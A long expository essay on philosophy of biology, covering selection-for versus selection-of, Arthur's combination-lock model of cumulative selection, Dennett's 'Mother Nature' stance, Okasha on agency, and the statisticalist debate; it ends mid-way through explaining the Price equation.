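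Frogs are a harder case. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers usually assume for simplicity that, where frogs evolved, these things were flies. Was there selection for catching small dark things, flies, or food? Artiga reports that Sterelny chose flies, while Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro chose food, because flies would have been useless to frogs if they had not been nourishing. All three reasoned in much the same way, but they reached different answers because they imagined different cases in which these properties did not occur together.

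This is a small problem for someone who only wants to know what caused frogs' tongues to evolve. Flicking at small dark things got the frogs flies, the flies fed them, and fed frogs had more young. These are all steps in one causal story, and Sober's definition doesn't require us to pick one. The problem is greater for philosophers who want evolution to fix what a frog's brain state represents, because they need a single answer. Greenness in the toy differs from all these steps because it played no part in getting the balls to the bottom.

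### The children in the classroom

Sober argued in 1984 that selection for dark wings can explain why nearly all the moths in a wood are dark, but not why a particular moth is dark. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the boys, can. Sam can read because somebody taught him. If he had not learned, he would be outside the room, rather than inside it and unable to read.

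Sober thought natural selection worked in the same way. It can explain why a population has the makeup it does, as well as how long an individual lives and how many young it has. The individual's inheritance and development explain why it has its traits.

The classroom door has no effect on which children are born or what they learn, whereas the moths that survive are the parents of the next generation. Karen Neander built her reply to Sober on this difference. She argued that he was thinking about a single round of selection, in which the variants already exist and some disappear. Over many rounds, selection also changes which variants can arise next.

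A trait may need two rare changes, A and B, where B does nothing without A. If one moth in a wood of 1,000 has A, and B appears in a moth at random, the chance that it appears in the moth with A is one in a thousand. But if A helps its bearers, and selection spreads it until every moth has it, B will always appear alongside A. Selection for A has then made the combination a thousand times more likely, before any moth has had it. Neander concluded that selection can help to explain why a complex trait exists at all, and so why an individual has it.

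The argument is strong for an eye, which needed many changes, most of them useless until others were in place, but it fails for dark wings, which took only one mutation.

Sober answered in 1995 by defending his original thesis. As Helgeson words it in *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". Sober can then allow that selection for A made it more likely that the wood would contain some moth with both changes, because that is a fact about the population. A particular moth has both changes because of the egg and sperm it came from. Without the earlier selection, other moths would have mated and other young would have hatched. This moth would probably never have existed, so we cannot say that it would have existed without B.

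Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened the argument, and Jonathan Birch attacked it. According to Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, what selection can explain would depend, surprisingly, on origin essentialism, the doctrine that an individual could not have had a different origin. He argues that the mistake is a bad counterfactual test of what is relevant to an explanation. Such a test might be too strict. For example, a pot is round because a potter threw it on a wheel. If she hadn't, the pot would not have had a different shape, because it would not have existed. But her throwing it surely helps to explain its shape.

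Philosophers broadly agree that answering no, as Sober does, requires a metaphysical theory of what makes an individual in another possible history the same individual as this one. Helgeson points this out in a later paper, *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, and argues that answering yes requires such a theory too. Population genetics does not supply one. A biologist can count moths and trace genes without asking whether this very moth could have had other parents, so it would be odd if her claim that selection caused the population's colour depended on the answer.

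### Twenty-three letters

The claim that selection helps to bring complex traits into existence depends on how much difference it makes to keep what earlier rounds achieved, not on how we identify individuals. That difference can be calculated. Neander used the example of a lottery with seven numbers between 1 and 30. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), used a line from *Hamlet* without its spaces, METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Arthur puts Dawkins's line on a combination lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and works out how many spins it takes to reach the line.

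If every wheel spins every time, the whole line has to come up in a single spin. The chance of that is 1 in 26^23, so it takes about 3.5 × 10^32 spins on average. At one spin a second, Arthur puts the wait at 10^25 years, around a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

Now suppose the lock keeps its correct letters and spins only the other wheels. In one version, it keeps a correct letter only if every letter to its left is also correct. The first wheel takes 26 spins on average. On the spin that gets the first wheel right, the second has a 1 in 26 chance of being right too, and then it needs no more spins. Otherwise it needs another 26 on average. So the second wheel adds 25 spins on average, as does each of the other 21. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 spins, or a little under ten minutes.

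In the other version, a correct letter stays wherever it appears, so all 23 wheels make progress at once. About half of them are right after 18 spins, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting for the last few. Arthur's approximation for this case is 26(ln 23 + 0.577), which gives about 96 spins, or a minute and a half.

| What the lock keeps | Spins for L letters | L = 23 | L = 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
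| Nothing | 26^L | 3.5 × 10^32 | 1.2 × 10^65 |
| Correct letters, in order | 26L − (L − 1) | 576 | 1,151 |
| Correct letters, in any order | about 26(ln L + 0.577) | about 96 | about 114 |

Doubling the length of the line squares the time a random search takes. It roughly doubles the time if the letters must come in order, and adds only about 18 spins if they can come in any order.

Adding more locks helps the random search very little. A billion spins of one lock would be enough to find a line of about six letters, and a billion spins on each of a billion locks would be enough for about twelve. Arthur uses this to dismiss explanations that rely on large numbers alone, such as the idea that among so many planets one was bound to develop a climate that suits life. The number of planets matters only through its logarithm, which is small.

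Organisms can't usually make changes in any order, because they have to survive at every stage. Arthur compares this with the word game in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. This takes four changes if any string of letters is allowed, but five if every step has to be a word, as in the route through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Arthur regards his two versions of the lock as bounds, with real cases between them. But the ordered version is the worst case only among cases where a route exists and every step on it gets one more letter right. The step from TEAL to TELL brings the player no closer to TAIL. A process that kept only improvements could get stuck at TEAL, while one that also allowed harmless changes might get past it.

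### Why a sieve is not enough

Huxley's example of a natural sieve for sand and gravel did not settle whether sorting could produce an eye. Sober's toy is also a sieve. Neander discussed a similar device with a series of increasingly fine meshes. Someone pours gravel in at the top, and only the finest grains come out at the bottom. The effects seem to build up from one mesh to the next.

We could try to find Dawkins's line with such a sieve. We would start with a heap of paper slips, each carrying 23 random letters. The first mesh lets through the slips that begin with M, about 1 in 26. The second lets through those with E in second place, about 1 in 26 of the rest. After 23 meshes, only slips with the right line remain. To expect even one, though, we would need to start with 26^23 slips. Filtering in stages doesn't reduce that number, because the sieve can only let through slips that were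 already in the heap. The lock holds only one line at a time. It reaches the right line because, after each success, it produces new letters alongside the ones it has kept.

Arthur generalizes this in three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection. In paraphrase:

1. The features of a system vary at random over time (variation).
2. Some states of the system last longer than others (differential persistence).
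3. How long its current state lasts is similar to how long its recent states lasted (memory).

The sieve fails the first condition, since nobody adds new grains. Arthur gives a natural example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen: weathering dissolves the feldspar and mica in granite and leaves the quartz, which ends up as a beach. Drift fails the second condition, and a random search fails the third. The lock meets all three. With all 23 letters wrong, it gains at least one correct letter on 59% of spins, so that state rarely lasts long. With one letter wrong, it stays that way for 26 spins on average.

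Cumulative selection does not need perfect memory, and it appears to fade gradually as memory gets worse. Suppose each correct wheel also has some chance of spinning again, so that the lock can lose letters it has found. Arthur calculates a threshold for this chance in the version without an order, and for this lock it is about 1 in 550 per wheel per spin. He writes that above such a threshold the search becomes effectively random, which seems too strong. If the chance were 1 in 100, more than five times the threshold, his own formula implies that in the long run four-fifths of the letters would be right at any given time. The complete line would then show on about 6 spins in every 1,000, far more often than guessing would produce it.

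### The target

Somebody had to choose the line that the lock compares each letter with, so the model seems to include the kind of selector that Darwin's critics suspected. Dawkins himself warned that the model is misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal.

Arthur defends the target as a way of asking a question backwards. We already have eyes, and we want to know whether random changes could have produced them from a light-sensitive membrane in a reasonable time, so the model takes the known result as its end point and measures how long it would take to reach. The answer would be much the same for any other line of 23 letters. Arthur adds that any sensible English phrase could count as success, but the mathematics would be much harder. He also offers a forward reading, in which the target stands for the single best form in a given environment and each correct letter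 for a change that raises fitness there.

The second reading removes the goal, but it also shows that the model takes for granted that every step helps. The lock keeps the M of METHINKS because M belongs to the final line, although M alone means nothing. A population of animals keeps a change only if the change helps now, or at least does little harm. A membrane that senses light spread, if the usual account is right, because sensing light helped the organisms that had it. Its later use in an eye had no effect on whether it spread. The arithmetic shows that cumulative selection is fast enough when every step helps. Someone who explains a real trait this way still has to show that the steps did help.

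Every letter on the lock is also equally easy to get, and organisms do not vary like that. In *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, Rama (2025) describes the standard picture of evolution, in which mutation supplies variants at random and selection explains why the useful ones persist. He objects that this leaves out development, the process by which an egg becomes an adult. In his view, we need facts about how organisms develop to explain why a trait first arose and why it keeps appearing in each generation. If he is right, selection could still be a cause of the trait, but it would be a smaller part of the explanation than it is in the lock example.

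### One lock or many

Arthur's model has only one lock, which makes no copies of itself, and no other lock fails while it succeeds. Sober's definition, by contrast, refers to reproductive success in a population, and in 1984 he called natural selection "intrinsically population level". On his view, one moth in an empty wood could not undergo natural selection, because there would be no other variant to do better than.

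Arthur agrees that the lock does not meet Lewontin's conditions and so does not evolve by natural selection. He argues that it is still a case of selection, and that natural selection is the special case in which the system is a population and its states persist through reproduction. He wants the wider category to cover things like the Earth's living systems as a whole. Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould had objected that the Earth cannot have evolved to keep itself fit for life, because there is only one Earth and it does not reproduce. Arthur replies that a succession of global ecosystems could still undergo cumulative selection, with each collapsing in a mass extinction and a new one following. Enough species would have to survive in refuges to carry something over, because the process would be a random search if each new ecosystem started from nothing. His other examples range from a grove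 of aspens to the training of neural networks.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "select". Arthur says that selecting only requires several options, since a diner can select a dish with one copy of the menu and a listener can select a station with one radio. He is right that neither needs a population. But both examples involve a chooser, so they are awkward analogies for a process that is supposed to work without one.

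A more serious difficulty is how Arthur measures persistence. To fit natural selection into his scheme, he calculates how long a population stays close to its present make-up, and finds that this time is proportional to 1/(sp(1 − p)). The result is the same when 1% of the moths are dark as when 99% are, so a mostly pale population in a sooty wood counts as just as persistent as a mostly dark one, although only the dark one suits the wood. The population changes from mostly pale to mostly dark, and not back again, because dark moths leave more offspring than pale ones, which is the comparison between variants that Sober's definition requires.

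With a single lock, we have to compare the states it passes through, but we can still ask Sober's causal question. If the wheels were painted, and the paint behind every correct letter happened to be green, the finished line would be all green, but the lock would have kept each wheel because of its letter, not its color.

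## 1987 to 2026: reasoning as if natural selection were an agent

Sober's definitions explain how selection can favour one trait over another without an agent choosing between them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that there is no such agent, but in 1987 he proposed that biologists reason as if natural selection were one, "Mother Nature", and ask what she had in mind when she gave birds wings.

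Dennett called this kind of reasoning the intentional stance. We take this stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing a chess computer in practice predicts its next move by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do. In principle, she could instead trace the currents through its circuits (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance).

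### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's main example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a certain physical state and accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state. We say the machine has made a mistake because its owners wanted quarters, not because of anything in the physics.

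Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters between 1966 and 1984, so the machine responds to both in the same way. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett held that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked the machine because it could detect balboas, it was a balboa detector from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, its response to the first balboa meant nothing, and it became a balboa detector only when somebody saw that it was useful.

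Few philosophers would object to this account of a drinks machine, but Dennett also applied it to people. He imagined a person who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to guard her sleeping body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps make alliances with other robots, but all its goals derive from hers. Dennett cited Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and concluded that our purposes derive from natural selection much as the robot's derive from its builder.

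But the franchise-holder makes a choice, and we could ask him what he wanted the machine for. Dennett accepted that natural selection represents nothing and that there is nobody to ask. When two accounts of what an organ is for fit the evidence equally well, he thought neither was the correct one. On this view, there would then be no further fact for philosophers to discover about whether frogs evolved to catch flies or small dark things.

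### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett's best case for Mother Nature is the behaviour of some ground-nesting birds. When a predator comes near the nest, the parent flutters away as if it had a broken wing. The reason to do this is that a predator expecting an easy meal will follow the parent and miss the chicks. No bird goes through this reasoning, but the display evolved because it deceives predators. *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) quotes Dennett as saying that only "Mother Nature herself" recognised this reason, and adding, "That is to say: nobody." Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales".

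Why mention her, then? Dennett argued that a purely physical record of every encounter between these birds and their predators would be enormously long and would miss the pattern that lets us predict the next one. He also thought that anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has already accepted that natural selection discriminates between reasons, because this requires selection for a trait and not just selection of it. (Fodor rejected Mother Nature altogether.)

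Dennett's second argument is weaker than his first. On Sober's account, the display is for luring predators away because birds that lured them away raised more chicks. This causal claim can be true even if nothing recognised the reason, in any sense of "recognised". The first argument is harder to answer because biologists do need a shorter way to describe the pattern than listing every encounter.

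### An agent whose beliefs do no work

Von Bülow tests Dennett's proposal by trying to carry it out. His Mother Nature resembles a breeder who wants animals that reproduce better than the rest of their population. She also needs beliefs, such as that sharp eyes help animals survive in one place and that eyes do more harm than good in a dark cave.

The beliefs we attribute to people help explain what they do partly because those beliefs can be false. A driver who wanted to stop may have kept going because he mistook the clutch for the brake. Mother Nature "believes" that sharp eyes help only in the sense that sharp-eyed animals leave more young. Lightning might kill most of the sharp-eyed animals in one year, but von Bülow thinks such accidents are astronomically unlikely to keep a useful variant from spreading in the long run. We therefore never have to say that a trait spread because Mother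 Nature wrongly thought it would help, so we can leave out her beliefs and say that it spread because it helped.

He underestimates chance. Most helpful new mutations are lost within a few generations, while only a few animals carry them, and in a small population drift can spread a slightly harmful variant to every member. But his mistake does not justify Dennett's proposal. A biologist who finds a harmful variant in every animal on a small island will explain it by the size of the population, without attributing poor judgement to Mother Nature.

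Von Bülow also asks how much of nature this agent is supposed to manage. Selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping. A single agent who did both would be working against herself, so he thinks we can at best imagine a separate agent for each population.

His alternative is the "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps increasing some quality by repeatedly favouring whatever has more of it. In natural selection that quality is reproductive success. Other traits spread because they contribute to it, as the broken-wing display does by protecting chicks. The same stance applies to immune systems, learning by reward and punishment, and genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that breed solutions to a problem.

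We still have to find out what contributes to what, and von Bülow concedes that the selection stance alone is not enough for this. To see why a feigned broken wing works, we have to think about what the predator is after and what it will mistake for easy prey. That reasoning treats the predator, rather than natural selection, as an agent.

### The organism or the process

The philosopher Samir Okasha based his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) on the same division. He uses the term "agential thinking" for when biologists borrow notions used to describe rational people, such as goals, interests and strategies, and apply them elsewhere in nature. In type 1, they apply these notions to things that have evolved, usually organisms. In type 2, they apply them to natural selection itself. Wilson reports in a review of the book that Okasha finds type 1 well grounded and thinks type 2 often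 leads to confusion.

On Okasha's account, we can justify treating an organism as an agent by pointing to its goal-directed behaviour, its flexible responses to its surroundings, or its adaptations. A cactus shows little behaviour, but we can describe its spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it.

Okasha also requires unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. Some flowering plants don't meet this requirement because genes in their mitochondria stop them from making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed and not through pollen, so these genes can spread if a plant that makes no pollen sets more seed. Okasha thinks we can call this male sterility the goal of the mitochondrial genes, though we cannot sensibly call it the plant's goal.

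Wilson objects that people are agents although they often want incompatible things. If a plant can also be an agent with some disunity, then a conflict with its mitochondria does not force us to talk about what the genes want. He is right that the condition gives no sharp rule, but it still separates clear cases. Okasha told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, that a herd of buffalo is basically many buffalo living together, while honeybees divide the work of their colony among queen and workers. It is much easier to say what a bee colony is trying to do than what a herd is trying to do.

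Godfrey-Smith distrusts reasoning about natural selection as if it were an agent. In 2009 he took up the biologist Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia", for the tendency to see schemes and strategies behind whatever evolution produces. The danger is that once we have thought of a scheme that would explain a trait, we stop checking whether the trait spread for that reason. Dennett did not give up this way of reasoning. He praises Godfrey-Smith's book highly in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book, but he titled his review "Homunculi Rule", homunculi being little agents inside a larger one.

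Treating selection as an agent requires something that could be its goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that Darwinism rules out a goal for the process of evolution but leaves room for goals in the organisms it produces. He discusses two marks of goal-directed processes proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Such processes reach the same end from different starting points, and they keep heading there when disturbed. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of its blood near 90%.

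The moths in the sooty wood seem to pass this test. If dark moths keep their advantage and chance plays no part, nearly all the moths will end up dark whatever fraction is dark at the start, and a storm that kills many dark moths only delays this. But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel added another requirement to exclude the marble, so passing the first two tests does not show that a population has a goal.

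### Selection that lowers average success

Selection might count as an agent if it reliably increased something worth increasing, such as average fitness. In the moth example, it does. If pale moths leave one offspring each and dark moths leave 1.1, average fitness is 1 + 0.1p, where p is the fraction of dark moths, so it rises as dark moths spread. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured populations as climbing hills of average fitness. More recently, the biologist Alan Grafen has tried to connect the mathematics of changing gene frequencies with that of an individual maximising its fitness. A general proof would justify biologists in treating animals as if they were maximisers. Okasha concludes that no theory shows that selection generally maximises fitness, so biologists have to establish case by case how well adapted organisms are.

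A simple game shows how the average can fall. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although two cooperators do better than two defectors. Assume also that offspring behave exactly as their parents did and that parents die after breeding.

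Let p now be the fraction of cooperators. A cooperator expects 3p offspring, since it has 3 if it meets another cooperator and none otherwise. A defector expects 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + p however common they are, and they spread. The average for the whole population is

p(3p) + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p².

This falls whenever p falls. If the population starts with one defector in every hundred animals, it changes as follows.

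| Generation | Defectors | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 42% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 97% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

The average keeps falling towards 1, a third of what a population of cooperators would have. A defector does well only while there are cooperators to exploit, and its success makes cooperators rarer. The moth case differs because a dark moth's advantage did not depend on which other moths were in the wood.

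A chooser who cared about the population would have stopped the first defectors from breeding, which would have kept the average at 3, the highest possible in this game. Or she could have let every animal breed but paired cooperators only with cooperators. Cooperators would then have had 3 offspring each and defectors 1, so selection itself would have removed the defectors. She would have needed little foresight, because the average starts to fall in the first generation.

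We could instead say, as von Bülow does, that Mother Nature wants animals that reproduce better than the others in their population. Defectors always do, so she succeeds in every generation, but this only redescribes the fact that defectors leave more offspring. It doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the formula. It also makes for an odd kind of progress, which von Bülow's selection stance assumes, since the defectors at the end have far fewer young than the cooperators they replaced.

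Treating each animal as an agent works much better, because it correctly predicts which behaviour will spread. An animal that wanted as many young as possible would defect, since defecting yields 5 young rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. This supports Okasha's preference for treating organisms as agents.

The result depends on animals meeting at random in a single population. Okasha explained to Carroll that a group of altruists would probably beat a group of selfish individuals, but that selfish individuals would do better within each group. Darwin had recognized both effects. Early mathematical models suggested that because groups last much longer than individuals, selfishness takes over within them before competition between groups can make much difference. Biologists have since become more willing to think that selection between groups matters.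 If it does, cooperation could spread because groups of cooperators do better, without anyone looking after the population as a whole.

### A gamble that no sensible animal would take

Treating organisms as agents that maximise their offspring is also sometimes a mistake. Birch, in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, explains a case that Okasha takes from the economist Arthur Robson. Every animal of type A has 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally likely. An animal of type B has 8 offspring or 1, also with equal chances, but each animal's outcome is independent of the others'.

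An animal that wanted offspring would rather be type A than type B. Both types have the same chance of a bad result, but type A's good result is better, so its expected number of offspring is 5, compared with 4.5 for type B. But type B will take over in the long run. If there are many type B animals, their good and bad luck averages out, and their numbers multiply by 4.5 every year. Over one good year and one bad year, they multiply by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, while type A's numbers multiply by only 9 × 1 = 9.

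When good and bad years affect all members of a type alike, the expected number of offspring in one generation is a poor predictor of which type will spread. Biologists instead use the geometric mean, which for type A is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3. It gives much more weight to bad years. If type A had no offspring in a bad year, its geometric mean would be zero, and it would die out in the first bad year.

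Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between an organism and its genes. He compares the gene to an investor who persuades several companies to move abroad, at high cost to each, to escape a risk to the whole country. He finds the comparison useful but thinks it is more fictional than ordinary talk about what an animal wants, because an animal with flexible behavior really does face options, whereas a gene doesn't try out different versions of itself and keep the best.

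Wilson gives an example where it is less clear whether to treat the gene or the organism as the agent. Some worker fire ants kill queens that lack a genetic variant the workers carry. We could say that the variant is eliminating its rival, or that the ants detect a difference between queens and attack some of them. Wilson doubts that the first description adds anything if the second explains the killings equally well. Either way, we need the gene to explain why the behaviour spread, but we don't need to treat it as having a goal.

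### Agents that really are organisms

For Okasha, calling an organism an agent usually describes how well adapted it is. Other writers think that organisms are agents in a stronger sense, and that evolutionary theory has neglected this. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh's definition of agency as "the capacity to pursue a goal-state and sustain that state despite perturbations". A bacterium that swims towards oxygen, and turns back towards it when a current carries it away, would be an agent by this definition, even though it has no thoughts about oxygen.

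In the draft chapter *Let's Not Begin With Natural Selection* (2019, last revised December 2024), Talbott argues that biologists have taken agency away from organisms and given it to natural selection. Biologists write, for example, that selection shapes bodies, targets genes and polices mutations. Jerry Coyne has replied to similar complaints that such phrases are shorthand, and that no outside force acts on individuals. Talbott calls this a subterfuge. He thinks that biologists who say a process produces results once attributed to an intelligent agent have kept the agent and renamed it.

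That does not follow, because dark moths can spread either when a breeder selects them or when birds overlook them, so similar results do not show that an agent is at work. Talbott has a better argument about where variants come from. He quotes the botanist Hugo de Vries, who wrote that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but not "the arrival of the fittest". Lewontin's conditions do assume organisms that can grow, repair themselves and produce young that differ from them. Neander's argument answers part of this, since spreading one change makes combinations with later changes more likely, but it does not explain how an organism turns a changed gene into a working wing.

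Talbott wants to fill this gap with an immaterial unity that directs each organism's parts. He proposes no observation that would distinguish such a unity's effects from physical development that biologists do not yet fully understand. He may be right that evolutionary theory needs a better account of organisms, but that is not evidence for his account.

Even if selection explains where an organism's purposes came from, we may still need those purposes to explain what it does. Desmond and Huneman illustrate the distinction with stags that compete for mates. Stags compete now because those that didn't compete left no young. That doesn't mean we could explain a stag's behaviour equally well without mentioning what it was trying to do. Some recent writers, including the biologist Sonia Sultan, go further and use "agency" for goal-directed activity that neither selection nor the organism's underlying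 mechanisms explain. The definition can't establish whether any organism has that kind of agency, so experiments are needed.

*The Deliberation Model* objects to Walsh's kind of account. It argues that if selection has already fixed how an animal responds to every stimulus, the animal no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. On its view, agency should mean weighing several goals in a situation that selection could not have "pre-decided", a term the paper acknowledges is a metaphor. It also argues that no set of commands could cover all the decisions of an animal with incomplete information, and cites a mathematical result about whether a general method can find the best plan under such conditions. But an animal can get by with a rule of thumb that is not the best plan, and selection could have shaped that rule.

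### Choosing a mate

One of the paper's main examples of deliberation is mate choice, in which animals come closest to being choosers in the full sense. A peahen that looks at several peacocks and mates with the one with the longest train is a chooser if she represents the males as options and picks him because of his train. Okasha points out that researchers still debate which animals have such representations, so whether she is a chooser is partly an empirical question.

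Her preference is also a selecting condition for the males. If most hens share it and sons inherit their fathers' trains, trains will get longer over the generations. No hen needs to want this; she only needs to compare the males in front of her. Darwin's owners who saved their best dogs in a famine also changed the breed without meaning to, but unlike the hens, they could have thought about future dogs.

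The result may even be bad for the population. Long trains could make peacocks easier for predators to catch and still spread if the extra matings outweighed the lost years of life. A breeder who wanted hardy birds would stop breeding from the males with the longest trains, but the hens would go on preferring them. The claim that selection for long trains caused them to spread is about the effects of many real choices, in which hens chose mates but not how later peacocks should look.

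## 2000 to 2026: whether selection is a cause or a statistical summary

Since about 2000, philosophers have argued over whether selection causes anything beyond what individual matings, births and deaths cause. A complete record of which peahen mated with which peacock, and of how many chicks each pair raised, would seem to account for every peacock in the next generation. Some philosophers hold that selection is itself a cause of change in a population. Statisticalists hold that the matings, births and deaths are the only causes, and that "selection" describes their combined result.

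### Populations as bodies, selection as a force

The statisticalists were attacking a view, set out in Sober's *The Nature of Selection*, that treats a population much as Newton treated a moving body. A body keeps the same speed and direction unless a force acts on it. The counterpart in population genetics is the Hardy–Weinberg law, which implies that gene frequencies stay the same in a very large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. When the frequencies change, biologists look for what changed them. Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, lists the four usual candidates as natural selection, mutation, migration and drift.

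Forces can also balance. Suppose again that dark moths in a sooty wood leave a tenth more offspring than pale ones. With exact copying and no drift, the dark fraction would approach 100%. But if mutation makes one in every thousand offspring of dark moths pale, the dark fraction settles at 98.9%, where mutation adds as many pale moths in each generation as selection removes. It is natural to describe this as two forces in balance, like the weight of a book and the push of the table under it.

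Drift is less like a force. A force has a direction as well as a size, and although we can estimate from the number of moths how far drift will move the dark fraction, we can't tell whether the fraction will go up or down. Christopher Stephens replied in 2004 that drift does have a direction, because in the long run it tends to remove variation. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which form will disappear, so we can't set drift against selection as we just did with mutation.

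Selection could be a cause even if the comparison with forces fails. Salt, for example, makes ice melt without pushing it in any direction. The statisticalists reject the comparison, and they also deny that biologists who explain a change by selection are naming its cause.

### Runs of coin tosses

Denis Walsh argued in "Chasing Shadows" (2000) that selection is a consequence of what happens to individual organisms, not a force acting on them. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew made a related argument in 2002 by separating two uses of "fitness". In one, a moth's fitness is how well its body and behaviour equip it to survive and breed. In the other, fitness is a number that biologists assign to a whole type, such as 1.1 expected offspring for dark moths, to predict how fast the type will spread. On their view, this number summarises what happens to many individual moths and isn't a further cause.

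Once we know how many offspring each type leaves on average, and that offspring resemble their parents, the rise in the dark fraction follows by arithmetic. Similarly, a football team that scores three goals to its opponents' one has won, but the score doesn't cause the win the way a striker's kick causes a goal.

Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, extended the argument to drift with a comparison to coin tosses. If we toss a fair coin ten times, we expect five heads, but about three runs in four give some other number. Suppose a run gives seven. Each coin landed as it did because of the flick of a thumb, the height of the toss and the surface of the table. Once we have listed these causes for all ten tosses, we don't need to add another called "chance" to explain the two extra heads, which are only the difference between what we expected and what we got.

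On this view, selection corresponds to the number we expect and drift to the departure from it. Both describe the same set of births and deaths, so we can't say that selection caused some of the deaths and drift caused the others. This fits Beatty's example, in which the deaths of dark moths that happened to settle on pale trunks looked like both selection and drift.

One could object that a run of tosses can have causes too. If somebody loads a die with lead so that it lands on six half the time, sixes become more common in a run of rolls, and surely the lead is a cause of that increase. A statisticalist can answer that the lead affects each roll, and that we then count the sixes. But anyone who wants more sixes in a run can get them by loading the die. It seems strange to grant that the lead caused every extra six but deny that it caused the increase.

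Some of the statisticalists' later claims are weaker. Bourrat reports that Ariew and colleagues argued in 2015 only that we can explain evolutionary change statistically without referring to causes, not that selection and drift aren't causes. Similarly, we can explain why pupils with the best marks in one test tend to do slightly worse in the next by saying that some of them were lucky the first time, without knowing what any pupil's luck consisted of. But a statistical explanation doesn't rule out a causal one. *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, 2017) still makes the stronger claim, denying that selection and drift are "discrete, apportionable causes".

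### One population or a thousand

In *The Pomp of Superfluous Causes* (2007), Walsh argued that the size of selection and drift depends on how we describe a population. If 100 coin tosses give 50 heads, they match our expectation exactly when we treat them as a single run. But if we divide the same tosses into ten runs of ten, five with seven heads and five with three, every run departs from what we expect, although no coin landed differently. Causes aren't supposed to depend on how we describe the world, so if drift is a cause, dividing the tosses shouldn't make it appear.

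Something similar can happen with selection. Suppose a meadow has 1,000 hollows, each with one "steady" moth, which always leaves two offspring, and one "risky" moth, which is equally likely to leave none or five. The risky type's share falls from 50% to zero in about half the hollows and rises to 71% (five of seven) in the rest. The average is about 36%, so if we treat each hollow as a population, we expect the steady type to gain. But if we treat the whole meadow as one population, the steady moths leave 2,000 offspring and the risky ones about 2,500, so the risky type's share rises to about 56%.

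In 2010 Walsh used reversals of this kind to argue that the sure-thing principle holds for causes but not for fitness. Under this principle, a drug that helps men and helps women must help people overall, as long as taking it doesn't change whether someone is a man or a woman. The principle fails for fitness because the steady type in the meadow is fitter within every hollow but less fit overall.

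But the two calculations measure different things. A hollow has seven young moths if the risky moth succeeds and only two if it fails, so the successes count for more in the meadow as a whole than in an average that weights every hollow equally. The same births can therefore raise the risky type's share of the meadow and lower its average share of a hollow.

We are also not entirely free to choose between the descriptions, because whether the moths form one population or a thousand depends partly on which moths compete with each other, and this affects which type spreads. If the young moths fly all over the meadow and compete for the same food, the share that matters for the next generation is 56%. If they stay where they hatched and each hollow has food for only two of them, whichever two those happen to be, it is 36%. A farmer could turn one situation into the other by moving the food.

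Northcott (2010), in *Walsh on causes and evolution*, answers Walsh by looking at causes whose joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, fertiliser might double the crop in a wet year and do nothing in a dry one. The fertiliser is still a cause, even though its effect depends on the rain. Northcott also quotes Walsh's remark that the only apparent difference between the two sides is that one calls certain statistical quantities (chiefly relative fitness and population size) causes, while the other withholds "that particular honorific". Northcott agrees, and concludes that the two sides disagree less about biology than about what causes and explanations are.

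### The Price equation

How much can statistics alone tell us about why a trait spread? The most general formula for change in a population is a good test. George Price published it in 1970, and Godfrey-Smith gives it in *Evolution and Natural Selection* as

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E<sub>W</sub>(ΔZ).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- Z is the measurement of some trait in one parent, such as the length of a moth's antennae in millimetres.
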